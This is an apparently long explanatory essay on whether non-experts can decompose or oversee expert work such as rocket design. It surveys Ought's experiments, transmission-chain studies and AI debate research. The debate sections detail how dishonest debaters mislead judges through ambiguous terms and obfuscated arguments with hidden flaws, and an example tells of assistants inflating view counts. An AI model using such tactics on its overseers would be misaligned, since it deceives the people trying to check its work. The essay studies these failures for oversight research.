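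The 41 players in the longest relay had more than enough time between them. They spent almost seven hours on a program to count pandigital step numbers, which use every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by exactly one, as in 9876543210. The program recorded which digits had appeared, but one faulty line marked the first digit of each number as missing, so 9876543210 would be treated as having no 9. The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program, and the ten minutes each player had wasn't enough.

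In another relay, players had to find the area enclosed by a circle and a jagged curve, to eight decimal places. After 13 attempts, their answer was off by one in the last place. This is the same general kind of problem as adding up the rocket's packets, but these players were programmers, and many of them had probably studied calculus.

One player later recalled sometimes spending a whole ten-minute turn reading a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The player did best when someone had already identified a self-contained job. In one problem about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

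Some programming tools are designed to supply jobs like that. Aghayi and LaToza's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* describes microtask programming, in which a developer might receive a short description of one function and a half-finished version of it, and be asked to add one more behaviour. But somebody must already have decided which functions the program needs. The relay players had to make those decisions in the same ten minutes they had for everything else.

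Players did invent some remedies. They began to label their notes so that the next person could see which parts to skip, and some spent their turns cleaning up the document and writing out the next steps. A reader of the post suggested making this official by telling one in every few players to only organise the notes. The reader argued that a player who opens a messy document planning to write code will lose time before deciding to tidy it instead. One player replied that people had come up with this strategy and written it out in at least one document.

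Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems than working alone. They say "probably" because they didn't compare the two rigorously. Goldhaber added in the comments that he didn't think one could conclude much about the larger question, since the groups may have failed because of the problems, the teams or the software. Ought decided not to continue the relays.

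The players also had a head start on the people in the rocket question, because they already knew how to program.

The experiments were also very small. Ought (2018) ran about 100 hours of them that year, half on the relay and half on software for question trees. That equals 400 people working for 15 minutes each, while the tree that paulfchristiano had in mind for general relativity has over a billion workers.

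### Judging one step at a time

In 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and began asking them to check experts' answers in pieces. Ought (2020) reports an experiment in which an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, using smaller claims that each rested on short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

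Each judge looked at one step, such as a smaller claim and its quotations, without seeing the review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps passed.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, guessing right on 20 of 51 claims. Judges did better when they saw the full arguments. Under the best rule for combining their estimates, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right.

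That figure is probably too flattering, because Ought chose the rule after seeing the results. The rule passed a step if roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave for it was above 23%. Judges who had seen no evidence scored 55% when Ought chose the best rule for them in the same way. A more ordinary rule, which passed a step if the 25th percentile of the estimates was above 50%, got 59% of the full arguments right. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

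The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only those words could easily take them for teenagers. The review made clear that they were adults, for example by mentioning that one had finished college, but the clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation.

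In another false argument, the smaller claims were about a film's political message and the reviewer's pleasure that people were seeing it despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing showed that the political message pleased them. The second expert could see this gap but was only allowed to quote, and no quotation could show that something was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the false arguments they accepted. An argument for a rocket could go wrong in the same way if every step is sound but none mentions that the propellant sloshes.

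Rejecting true claims may be the more serious problem for long arguments. Arguments in this experiment averaged about four steps, and 42% of the true ones passed. If the steps fail independently, each passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, a correct argument with 100 steps would have a one in a billion chance of passing. Ought thinks better instructions, more careful experts and rebuttals in the critic's own words would help, but it hadn't tested these changes.

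Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find anything more recent. Ought's project page lists no later experiments with people. The next entries, from 2022, describe tools for programs that divide a question among several calls to a language model.

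### A faster wheel

The relay players struggled because they had to understand what others had done. Knowledge might also build up without anyone understanding it, as the comparison with ants suggests. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which each participant improves something and passes it on to the next.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave French university students a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes the task. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and each student had five attempts to make it faster by sliding the weights in or out. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two attempts and their results.

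The wheel spins up more easily when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when they are slightly off balance in the right direction. Average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, and the fastest possible wheel reaches about 154. But when the researchers asked the students which of two wheels would be faster, the first and fifth students both scored about 4.5 out of 10.

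In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successors, but these chains improved no faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both effects, while 32 got one that covered a single effect and 18 got something irrelevant. Students who had read about one effect understood that effect better and the other one worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

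This is a problem for shared memory. If a worker stores a half-right explanation there, everyone who reads it may stop looking for the rest. It could be safer to store results separately from explanations, or to keep some workers from reading the explanations. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews the laboratory studies and gives some support for the second idea. It finds that cumulative improvement is more likely in larger groups, in groups whose members are only partly connected, and in groups that can use teaching or language.

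Passing on results doesn't always help, though. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect in an open-ended construction task*, children aged four and a half to six tried to build something as tall as possible. Those who had seen the previous two children's towers did no better than those who had seen none.

Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution, praised the wheel experiment but pointed out that the students didn't tinker at random. They avoided changes that would obviously slow the wheel, so they must have understood something. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a wider dispute among researchers over whether complex technology can develop without explicit causal understanding.

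Field evidence supports the first group. *Cultural evolution (2021)*, a commentary on a study of bow-making among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. But incomplete understanding can still be substantial, since a bow-maker might understand half of what makes a bow work.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested the question more directly in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, with 900 participants across two experiments. Some participants adjusted the wheel. Others moved four sliders that earned the same payoffs as the wheel's weights, without knowing a wheel was involved. A third group moved sliders whose payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random, so there was nothing to understand.

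| What participants worked with | Rise in payoff per generation, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A wheel | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |

Results improved from one participant to the next even when the sliders were shuffled, because people kept settings that had paid well. Participants whose sliders followed a pattern earned more, by about 11 pence in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Part of the gap in the first experiment was luck, because beginners tend to set all four sliders equally, and a balanced wheel always rolls. The second experiment removed that advantage. Understanding seems to have helped mostly in the early generations, when people were working out where to search. Knowing that the sliders controlled a wheel didn't help.

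So a chain of people can improve a design that none of them understands. But the wheel had only 20,736 possible settings (four weights with 12 positions each), and the best of 25 random settings would beat about 96% of them on average. If only one rocket design in a million works, finding one by random trials would take about a million tests. The F-1's engineers knew a great deal about engines and still needed about 2,000.

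Participants also got an accurate score for each wheel within half a minute. This matters more than the number of settings, because the chains improved by keeping whatever scored well. Amplification is meant for tasks that have no such score, or whose score arrives ten years later. The workers can use the chains' method only on the parts of a rocket that they can test quickly and cheaply.

### Are good divisions hard to find?

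In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people were optimistic about HCH because they misunderstood why bureaucracies fail. He thought bureaucracies fail mainly because they lack good interfaces, the places where one person's part of a job meets another's. People find it hard to divide a problem cleanly if nobody has divided it before. He added that anyone who could do this reliably could make a lot of money.

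Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. The companies could work separately because engineers knew what each stage's designers had to tell the next stage's designers, such as the stage's weight and the forces on the joint. But on an uncrewed flight in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length. Pulses in the engines' thrust made the structure vibrate, which disturbed the flow of propellant and made the pulses stronger. The problem came from how the parts interacted, so a group that had checked each part separately could have missed it.

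Finding a good division of the tasks by trial and error would take a lot of work. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten tasks into groups. A billion workers could assign more than 8,000 people to test each one, but there are about 8 × 10²³ ways to sort 30 tasks. The workers would also have to recognise a good division.

Wei Dai wasn't convinced that we can learn much about HCH from bureaucracies. People in real organisations have different interests, and each has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. In economists' theories, organisations waste effort mostly because of this. The workers in HCH are copies of one person who want the same thing, and their labour is in effect free. He asked why that wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of human organisations, although he was sceptical of HCH for other reasons.

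Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and didn't fight over credit, and that they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic, where honest, friendly housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They solved this by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The price helped because nobody could easily tell how much an outing was worth to someone else.

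The relay slightly supports Wentworth here. Its players were volunteers who all wanted the right answer, and they still spent whole turns catching up. But they were strangers with different habits. Copies of one person would write notes the same way, and after some training they might waste much less time.

Another commenter suggested that the overseer could pass the question undivided to a research community, in which many teams try different approaches and criticise one another, and almost all of the work goes into catching mistakes. Wentworth replied that managers often explain an entire problem to their staff, who then solve the wrong one because the words only approximate what the manager has in mind. A team told to "design a rocket that reaches orbit" might not realise that the overseer also wants it to carry a person.

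Free labour seems to answer much of the complaint about inefficiency. It helps less with Wentworth's main point, since a worker who doesn't know where a problem divides cleanly may not learn it from a thousand copies who don't know either. Workers designing a rocket could at least reuse the divisions that engineers have already found, but a group inventing a new technology would have none to reuse.

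### The demonstrations that didn't come

Christiano had expected experiments to settle much of this. In his 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he hoped they could find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them. He thought researchers could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. But he acknowledged that by 2020 the good demonstrations he had forecast within one or two years hadn't appeared. The only progress he could report was in experiments where people debated physics problems in front of a judge.

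This should count against him more if good demonstrations would have been easy to produce. Suppose you think there is an even chance that difficult work can be divided in this way. If it can, you expect a good demonstration within two years with 60% probability, and if it can't, you expect a misleadingly good one with 10% probability. If two years pass without either, your probability that the work can be divided should fall from 50% to about 31%. But if you had expected only a 20% chance of a demonstration even if the work can be divided, it should fall only to about 47%.

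Some supporters of factored cognition would choose the second set of numbers. They never expected a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way, and thought the trees would need stored answers or machine learning to grow large enough. Christiano's own forecast is closer to the first set.

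## How can an overseer judge engineering they could not do?

In a 2018 podcast interview, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. You can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things your AI could do. He expects people to keep developing technology about as fast as they can, so anyone who refuses will fall behind those who approve.

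The overseer of the rocket has the same choice. Her workers could try to build up the missing knowledge, or she could hire people or AI systems that already have it. She would then have to tell good work from bad. Suppose she pays a physicist according to how good his answers look to her. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues warn in *Writeup*, a 2020 report on experiments at OpenAI, that this rewards lazy and incorrect answers. An AI trained on her approval would have the same incentive.

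### Can you pick the better expert?

Wentworth, who argued that good ways to divide a problem are scarce, sees a similar difficulty in hiring. If you know too little about a field to tell real experts from prestigious fakes, you probably also know too little to choose someone who can do it for you. If you ask someone to pick your rocket engineer, you still have to pick that person. Wentworth concludes that no amount of delegation solves this problem.

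An overseer can probably judge engineering they could not do when its results are visible. If one company's last fifty rockets reached orbit and another's last five exploded, you don't need calculus to choose between them. But a track record helps much less with a new kind of rocket, or with faults that customers don't notice.

Wentworth's example of an unnoticed fault is a portable air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he described the top-rated model on Amazon, which had 4.7 stars. It blows hot air out of the window through a single hose. This lowers the pressure in the room, so warm air leaks in from outside. Buyers feel the cool air from the machine but don't blame the machine for the warm air. A second hose to draw in outdoor air would fix the problem for about $20. Wentworth expects the worst problems with AI to go unfixed for the same reason,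 which is that nobody notices them.

Christiano, one of several people who disagreed about the air conditioner, thought that having only one hose made it 25–30% less efficient, which he did not consider a disaster. Wentworth decided to test this on his own machine and published his prediction in *Preregistration*. He was about 90% confident that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by at least half, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected it to increase by 33–43%.

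Wentworth made the second hose out of cardboard and hung thermometers around the room. He reported these temperature differences in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*:

| Fan speed | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.4 °C | 12.6 °C | 10% |
| High | 10.4 °C | 12.3 °C | 19% |

Both predictions were too high, and Wentworth's was further off. But the room was 7.3 °C cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, so the test had measured a lot besides the machine's effect. Wentworth then used the room's temperature with the machine off as the baseline. On high fan, one hose cooled the room by 1.4 °C and two hoses by 2.8 °C, the doubling he had expected.

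He rightly warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it in advance. It was cooler outdoors when he tested the room with the machine off. If you subtract the 7.3 °C from each figure in the table instead, the second hose helps by about 60% on high fan and 30% on low.

Some readers also disputed what the test could show about buyers. One, who had developed consumer products, pointed out that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature on a hot day, which is what people buy it for. Another found that only three of the 694 models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses, and suggested that people who need cooling a few days a year sensibly buy the simple kind. A third replied that buyers probably don't realise how much cooling they lose, but the test couldn't settle whether they do.

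When Christiano reviewed his own estimate, he found two errors that happened to cancel out, one of which he had missed until a commenter pointed it out. He thought he would have found it himself with a few hours' thought, which he connected to his view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Two people who could do the physics misjudged a household appliance, which supports Wentworth. But Christiano could recognise his mistake once somebody had shown it to him, and an overseer of the rocket design might be able to do the same.

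### Following one disagreement to the bottom

In debate, a method proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems compete to convince a judge, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Suppose the overseer asks the two systems, Alice and Bob, how much propellant a rocket carries. Alice says 80 tonnes and Bob says 75.5.

1. Alice breaks her figure into 24 tonnes of kerosene and 56 tonnes of liquid oxygen. Bob accepts the kerosene but says there are only 51.5 tonnes of oxygen.
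2. Alice says that a cubic metre of liquid oxygen weighs 1.14 tonnes and that the tank holds 49.1 cubic metres. Bob accepts the weight but says the tank holds 45.2.
3. Alice says that the tank is a cylinder 2.5 metres across and 10 metres long. Bob accepts the width but says it is 9.2 metres long.
4. The judge measures the tank.

```
"The rocket carries 80 tonnes of propellant."     Bob: 75.5
 |
 |-- 24 tonnes of kerosene                        agreed
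 |
 |-- 56 tonnes of liquid oxygen                   Bob: 51.5
       |
       |-- 1.14 tonnes per cubic metre            agreed
       |
       |-- the tank holds 49.1 cubic metres       Bob: 45.2
             |
             |-- it is 2.5 metres across          agreed
             |
             |-- it is 10 metres long             Bob: 9.2

(judge measures)
```

If the tank is 9.2 metres long, Bob wins. The difference matters because, with 75.5 tonnes of propellant instead of 80, the rocket in the earlier packet calculations would gain about 4,690 m/s instead of 4,828.

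The judge accepts Alice's figure for the weight of liquid oxygen without checking it, because Bob, who wants to win, would have attacked it if it were wrong. This partly answers Wentworth, since the judge doesn't have to decide which of them is the better engineer, only which is right about the length of a tank. If Alice trains on thousands of such debates, she should learn that false claims lose and stop making them.

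But the method works only if Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, both of them mean the same thing by "the tank", and the dispute ends in something the judge can check. If Alice and Bob make the same mistake about oxygen, neither will raise it.

### Arguing about icebergs

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate with human debaters who understood the physics and judges who didn't. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means that might work. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

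The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. The researchers chose ones that smart, attentive people often get wrong. One is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

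The early debates, in which the two sides simply exchanged messages, didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones. They also split up problems in misleading ways, so that every claim was true but together the claims suggested the wrong answer.

The researchers responded with stricter rules. Each side had to state a few short claims, the other side could object to them, and the next round dealt with only one objection. The winner of the last round won the whole debate.

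The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In a debate about a larger piece of floating ice, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together or the ice alone. The ice alone displaces more water than before, but the total does not increase, and the water spills over only if it does. Whichever step his opponent attacked, the debater could say he had intended the other meaning. With only 250 characters per argument, his opponent struggled to explain the trick to the judge.

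Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to deal with this. A debater can question a copy of the opponent made when the opponent first used the word. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so when an answer was surprising, the human debaters could return to the earlier round and continue from there with the meaning fixed.

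The researchers also dropped one question about a slinky, the spring toy. Videos showed clearly what it does, but none of the debaters could explain why. The researchers didn't expect debate to work when an expert has evidence that something happens but can't explain it. An honest rocket engineer may often be in this position, because much of what engineers know about combustion is based on evidence without an explanation.

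### A mistake that neither side can find

The rules still assumed that an argument was right if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. The dishonest debaters learned to exploit this by making long arguments with a flaw that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020).

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is a prime number. Bob knows it isn't, because there is a quick test that shows a number has factors without finding them. Alice says it is prime and gives two reasons:

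- No whole number from 2 to 45 divides it.
- No whole number from 46 to 89 divides it.

If both claims were true, 8,051 would be prime, because a number this size that isn't prime must have a factor below 90. Bob knows at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which from his test. If he challenges the first, he loses, since the factors are 83 and 97.

With a number this small, he could find 83 by trying each possibility. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have factors but that nobody knows how to factor in a practical amount of time. Alice can keep splitting the possible factors into smaller ranges, and she will be right about almost every range that Bob challenges.

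Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a good judge, who could see that finding a factor is much harder than running Bob's test. The physics debates worried them more, because they could construct similar arguments for every question they had studied, and the arguments looked just like honest ones.

A dishonest engineer could do this with a rocket. Suppose Alice has to defend the claim that an injector is stable. She picks a supporting claim that would probably be true of a stable injector and has about an even chance of being true of an unstable one, such as "pressure waves die out before they reach the wall". She argues that this claim is true and that it implies stability. If the injector is unstable, either the supporting claim is false or it doesn't imply stability, and Alice may not know which. She then defends the supporting claim with another one chosen the same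 way. After a few layers, the mistake could be in almost any step.

Bob can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a long argument that is correct. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. She would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance.

If the judge trusts every argument that Bob can't fault, Alice can win with false claims, but rejecting all such arguments would mean giving up many correct designs. This is Christiano's accelerator dilemma again. The proof that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE avoids it by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano came to think that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions small enough for the debaters to verify with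 their own resources.

Honest experts also have trouble convincing an overseer. A test engineer who can tell from experience that an injector is stable would have to give the overseer a much longer argument made of simple steps, and she might miss an error in it herself. In the physics debates, partial versions of honest arguments already had 20 to 30 claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

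Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem and believed it might limit amplification as well as debate. A question tree can include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and the overseer may not be able to tell such a tree from a good one.

### Betting on where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the next round deals with that claim. In the last round, a human checks what is left. Before the first round, Bob also estimates how likely the original claim is to be true, and the closer his estimate is to Alice's answer, the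 more points she can expect. In later rounds, she gains points only if she correctly predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with four smaller ones, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is wrong. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice needs to pick one where his estimate is far off, but she will probably pick a true one, for which it is 25 percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 6 points, and by the fifth round it is about 0.1. Hiding the mistake therefore gains her very little.

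The theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims and has a sufficiently stable argument, her expected score is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

where d is the number of rounds below the first and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If Alice is right on only a fraction c of the questions, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average score at or below

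c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η (eta) is a margin that Bob can make smaller by doing more work. Alice therefore does best by being right as often as possible. The guarantee is about averages, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular rocket.

Stability means that the conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of the smaller claims. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon), the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. With twelve studies, eight of them favourable, the claim fails only if at least two of the favourable ones are flawed, so ρ is 4. If the claim needed all twelve studies to be right, ρ would be 12.

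Alice and Bob need roughly ρᵈ debates before training has a useful signal, so the number depends heavily on ρ. Suppose they split every claim into four, five times over, to get 1,024 small claims. If each conclusion needs all four of its subclaims, ρ is 4 and they need around 4⁵ = 1,024 debates, which saves no work over checking every small claim. If each conclusion still holds when one subclaim is wrong, ρ is 2 and they need around 2⁵ = 32 debates.

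Rockets look bad by this standard, since one failed valve can destroy the vehicle, but safety margins help. A tank built for 40% more pressure than it will face should survive a small error in somebody's calculation. Alice can also offer several independent reasons for a claim, so that an error in one matters much less. For example, she could support her figure for the propellant with the size of the tanks, the weight of the rocket before and after filling, and the total from the truck deliveries.

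If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates the argument, and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

In July 2026 they also corrected an error in the main theorem. The corrected proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct that strategy needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's work also grows with the number of subclaims, by a factor of 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten.

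Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments could have done better with independent lines of evidence. If most true claims about rockets have stable arguments, the new protocol could be very useful, but nobody has shown that they do.

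### How well do non-experts judge?

Without expert help, even clever people with a library do badly on hard questions outside their field. For *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues gave 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in other fields. They could use the whole web, but not AI assistants. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the right field got 65%. That is discouraging for workers with 15 minutes each and a store of textbooks, at least if they work alone.

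More recent experiments give the judges AI help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people's answers before and after they read a debate. It also tests consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that may be wrong.

| What the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, tested on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% |
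| A single expert's argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant. The percentages in that row are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, so the experiment was probably small. The improvement of 16 percentage points is still considerable, but 58% is far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted, and too low for an overseer who has to approve rockets.

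Debate also did better than a single adviser in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9% overall with debate and fell by 1.3% with an adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models that played judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

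Such an adviser is easy to outperform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with a harder comparison, in which people could consult a strong AI model that gave its own best answer. The participants were unlikely to have any knowledge of the topics that the model lacked. Giving the human judges extra help brought no overall advantage over letting them consult the model. The researchers knew of no published test in which any method of this kind had done better than simply consulting a modern frontier model.

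This result is less damaging to debate than it may seem. If a model is right about 90% of rocket parts, an overseer who approves everything scores 90%, which is hard to beat, but she also approves every faulty part. Her most important task is to catch the model's errors, especially when it is trying to get her to approve a bad design, and average accuracy doesn't measure how well she does this.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measures how often people catch hidden defects. Each of its 36 participants supervised AI agents that wrote code for six tasks. Two tasks contained an obvious defect, two a silent one and two none. Participants fixed the silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Those who said they were good at programming in Python tended to do better, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results give Wentworth some support,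 because even people who knew something about the subject missed many of the defects, and knowing how to manage an AI was no substitute for knowing how to program.

The gap between overseers and AI systems will probably grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which weaker AI systems oversaw stronger ones in four games. Of the four, debate had the highest rate of successful oversight for a given gap in ability, but the rate fell in every game as the stronger system improved. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such oversight methods in production.

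Barnes has argued for a different kind of experiment, which would test whether well-trained judges who study each question closely get the right answer very reliably, instead of whether they do slightly better than some baseline. That seems the right standard for rockets, but each judge may need hours for a single question.

### When the work checks itself

For some kinds of work, the overseer doesn't need to follow the expert's reasoning. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Even if the proof is a million lines long and comes from an AI that nobody trusts, the overseer only needs to trust the checking program and understand what the theorem states.

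The second of these can be difficult. Suppose an AI proves that its guidance software will never let the rocket tilt by more than two degrees. The proof might assume that the engine always swivels as fast as commanded and that the propellant doesn't slosh. Lean can't determine whether a real rocket behaves that way. The overseer would have to check the assumptions, and somebody who has never heard of sloshing won't notice that the proof leaves it out. Still, a list of assumptions is much shorter than a design, and debaters could argue about each one.

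A test stand does something similar for engines. Anybody can see whether an engine burns for three minutes at full thrust without exploding. An AI that understands combustion far better than the overseer can't persuade her that the gauges show something else, though she still has to be sure that they measure the right thing. Wentworth's air-conditioner test measured the wrong thing, even though he had chosen the measurement himself and published it in advance. He found that it mostly measured how cool the rest of the building was.

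Other faults take longer to appear. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners in regular service, broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 flights. On each flight, the air pressure inside had stretched the cabin a little, and cracks had slowly grown from where the metal was under most stress. The manufacturer had tested for this, and a section of cabin had lasted more than 15,000 simulated flights before failing, which seemed to leave a very large margin.

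But engineers had already pumped that section up to twice its normal pressure in an earlier test. This had stretched the metal at the weakest points and made it more resistant to cracking, so the section lasted far longer than the cabins that carried passengers. An overseer with no training could have understood this in a few minutes and could have checked the records to see whether the section had been used before. In a debate, she would have needed an opponent who already suspected that the earlier test mattered.

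## If no worker understands the design, whose intentions does it serve?

Even if the shared memory works and people who know no calculus design a rocket that reaches orbit, Yudkowsky would still be worried. He argues that good people don't necessarily make a good organisation if none of them understands what the organisation is doing. The expectation that they would is part of the appeal of building an organisation out of people, or out of models that imitate them.

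### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe what such an organisation would look like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He recounts this in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded, published with Christiano's replies. Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not unfair.

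The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man in a room speaks only English, but he answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, but Searle argues that since the man doesn't understand it, the room doesn't either.

Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but he is more interested in what happens to the man inside. If a note asks the man what he would like from a restaurant, the rulebook will produce an order. He may get fish even if he hates it, because he can't tell which symbols mean fish.

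A worker in the organisation has the same problem. She may be kind and careful, but she can act on her kindness only in matters she understands. Say she has to work out 3,000 × 0.1 ÷ 60, the speed that one packet of exhaust adds to a rocket. The answer is 5 whether the rocket carries a weather satellite or a nuclear warhead. Soviet engineers designed the R-7 as a nuclear missile, and in 1957 it put Sputnik into orbit. Yudkowsky adds that letting workers break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help. If she suspects the rocket is a missile and answers 4 instead, she can't tell where it will land.

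This can go wrong even if nobody means any harm. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu imagines an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants suggests increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, triples the number by counting every view three times.

Yudkowsky claims that the goodness of an organisation's members is not by itself a reason to expect the organisation to turn out well, though he doesn't claim that it must turn out badly. He thinks Christiano therefore needs a narrower assumption that is true, but he didn't know which one Christiano had in mind.

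### Refuse or gamble

The commenter who compared the workers to ants made this into an argument about hard scientific problems in general. His example was again brain uploading, and the argument has five steps:

1. However you split the problem, solving it takes the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist.
2. That reasoning has to accumulate new knowledge and combine it into new conclusions.
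3. The accumulating would happen in an artificial mind made of human transistors.
4. Nobody knows how to make such a mind safe unless they know how to make thinking safe in general.
5. So the workers either recognise the danger and refuse, or go ahead and risk a catastrophe.

He expected well-meaning workers to refuse, since they wouldn't know how to arrange themselves into a safe mind. The overseer would then get no rocket, which is safe but defeats the purpose of the organisation.

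The third step seems the weakest. The commenter himself thought that workers with a week each could avoid becoming transistors. De Prony's middle group also had a role in between. They turned formulas into instructions and knew what the tables were for, though they hadn't chosen the formulas. A worker could likewise know that her sum helps decide how much fuel a satellite launcher needs, even if she couldn't derive the method.

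But somebody has to tell the worker what her sum is for, and she can't check the explanation from the sum itself. She could ask other workers, but they might know only what somebody told them. Knowing the purpose of a task protects her from being misused only if the chain of explanations leads back to someone who can see the whole project.

Zhu's FAQ lists the open problems Christiano considered most important in his research. One is whether people can safely split up every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of human transistors.

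### Where would bad intentions come from?

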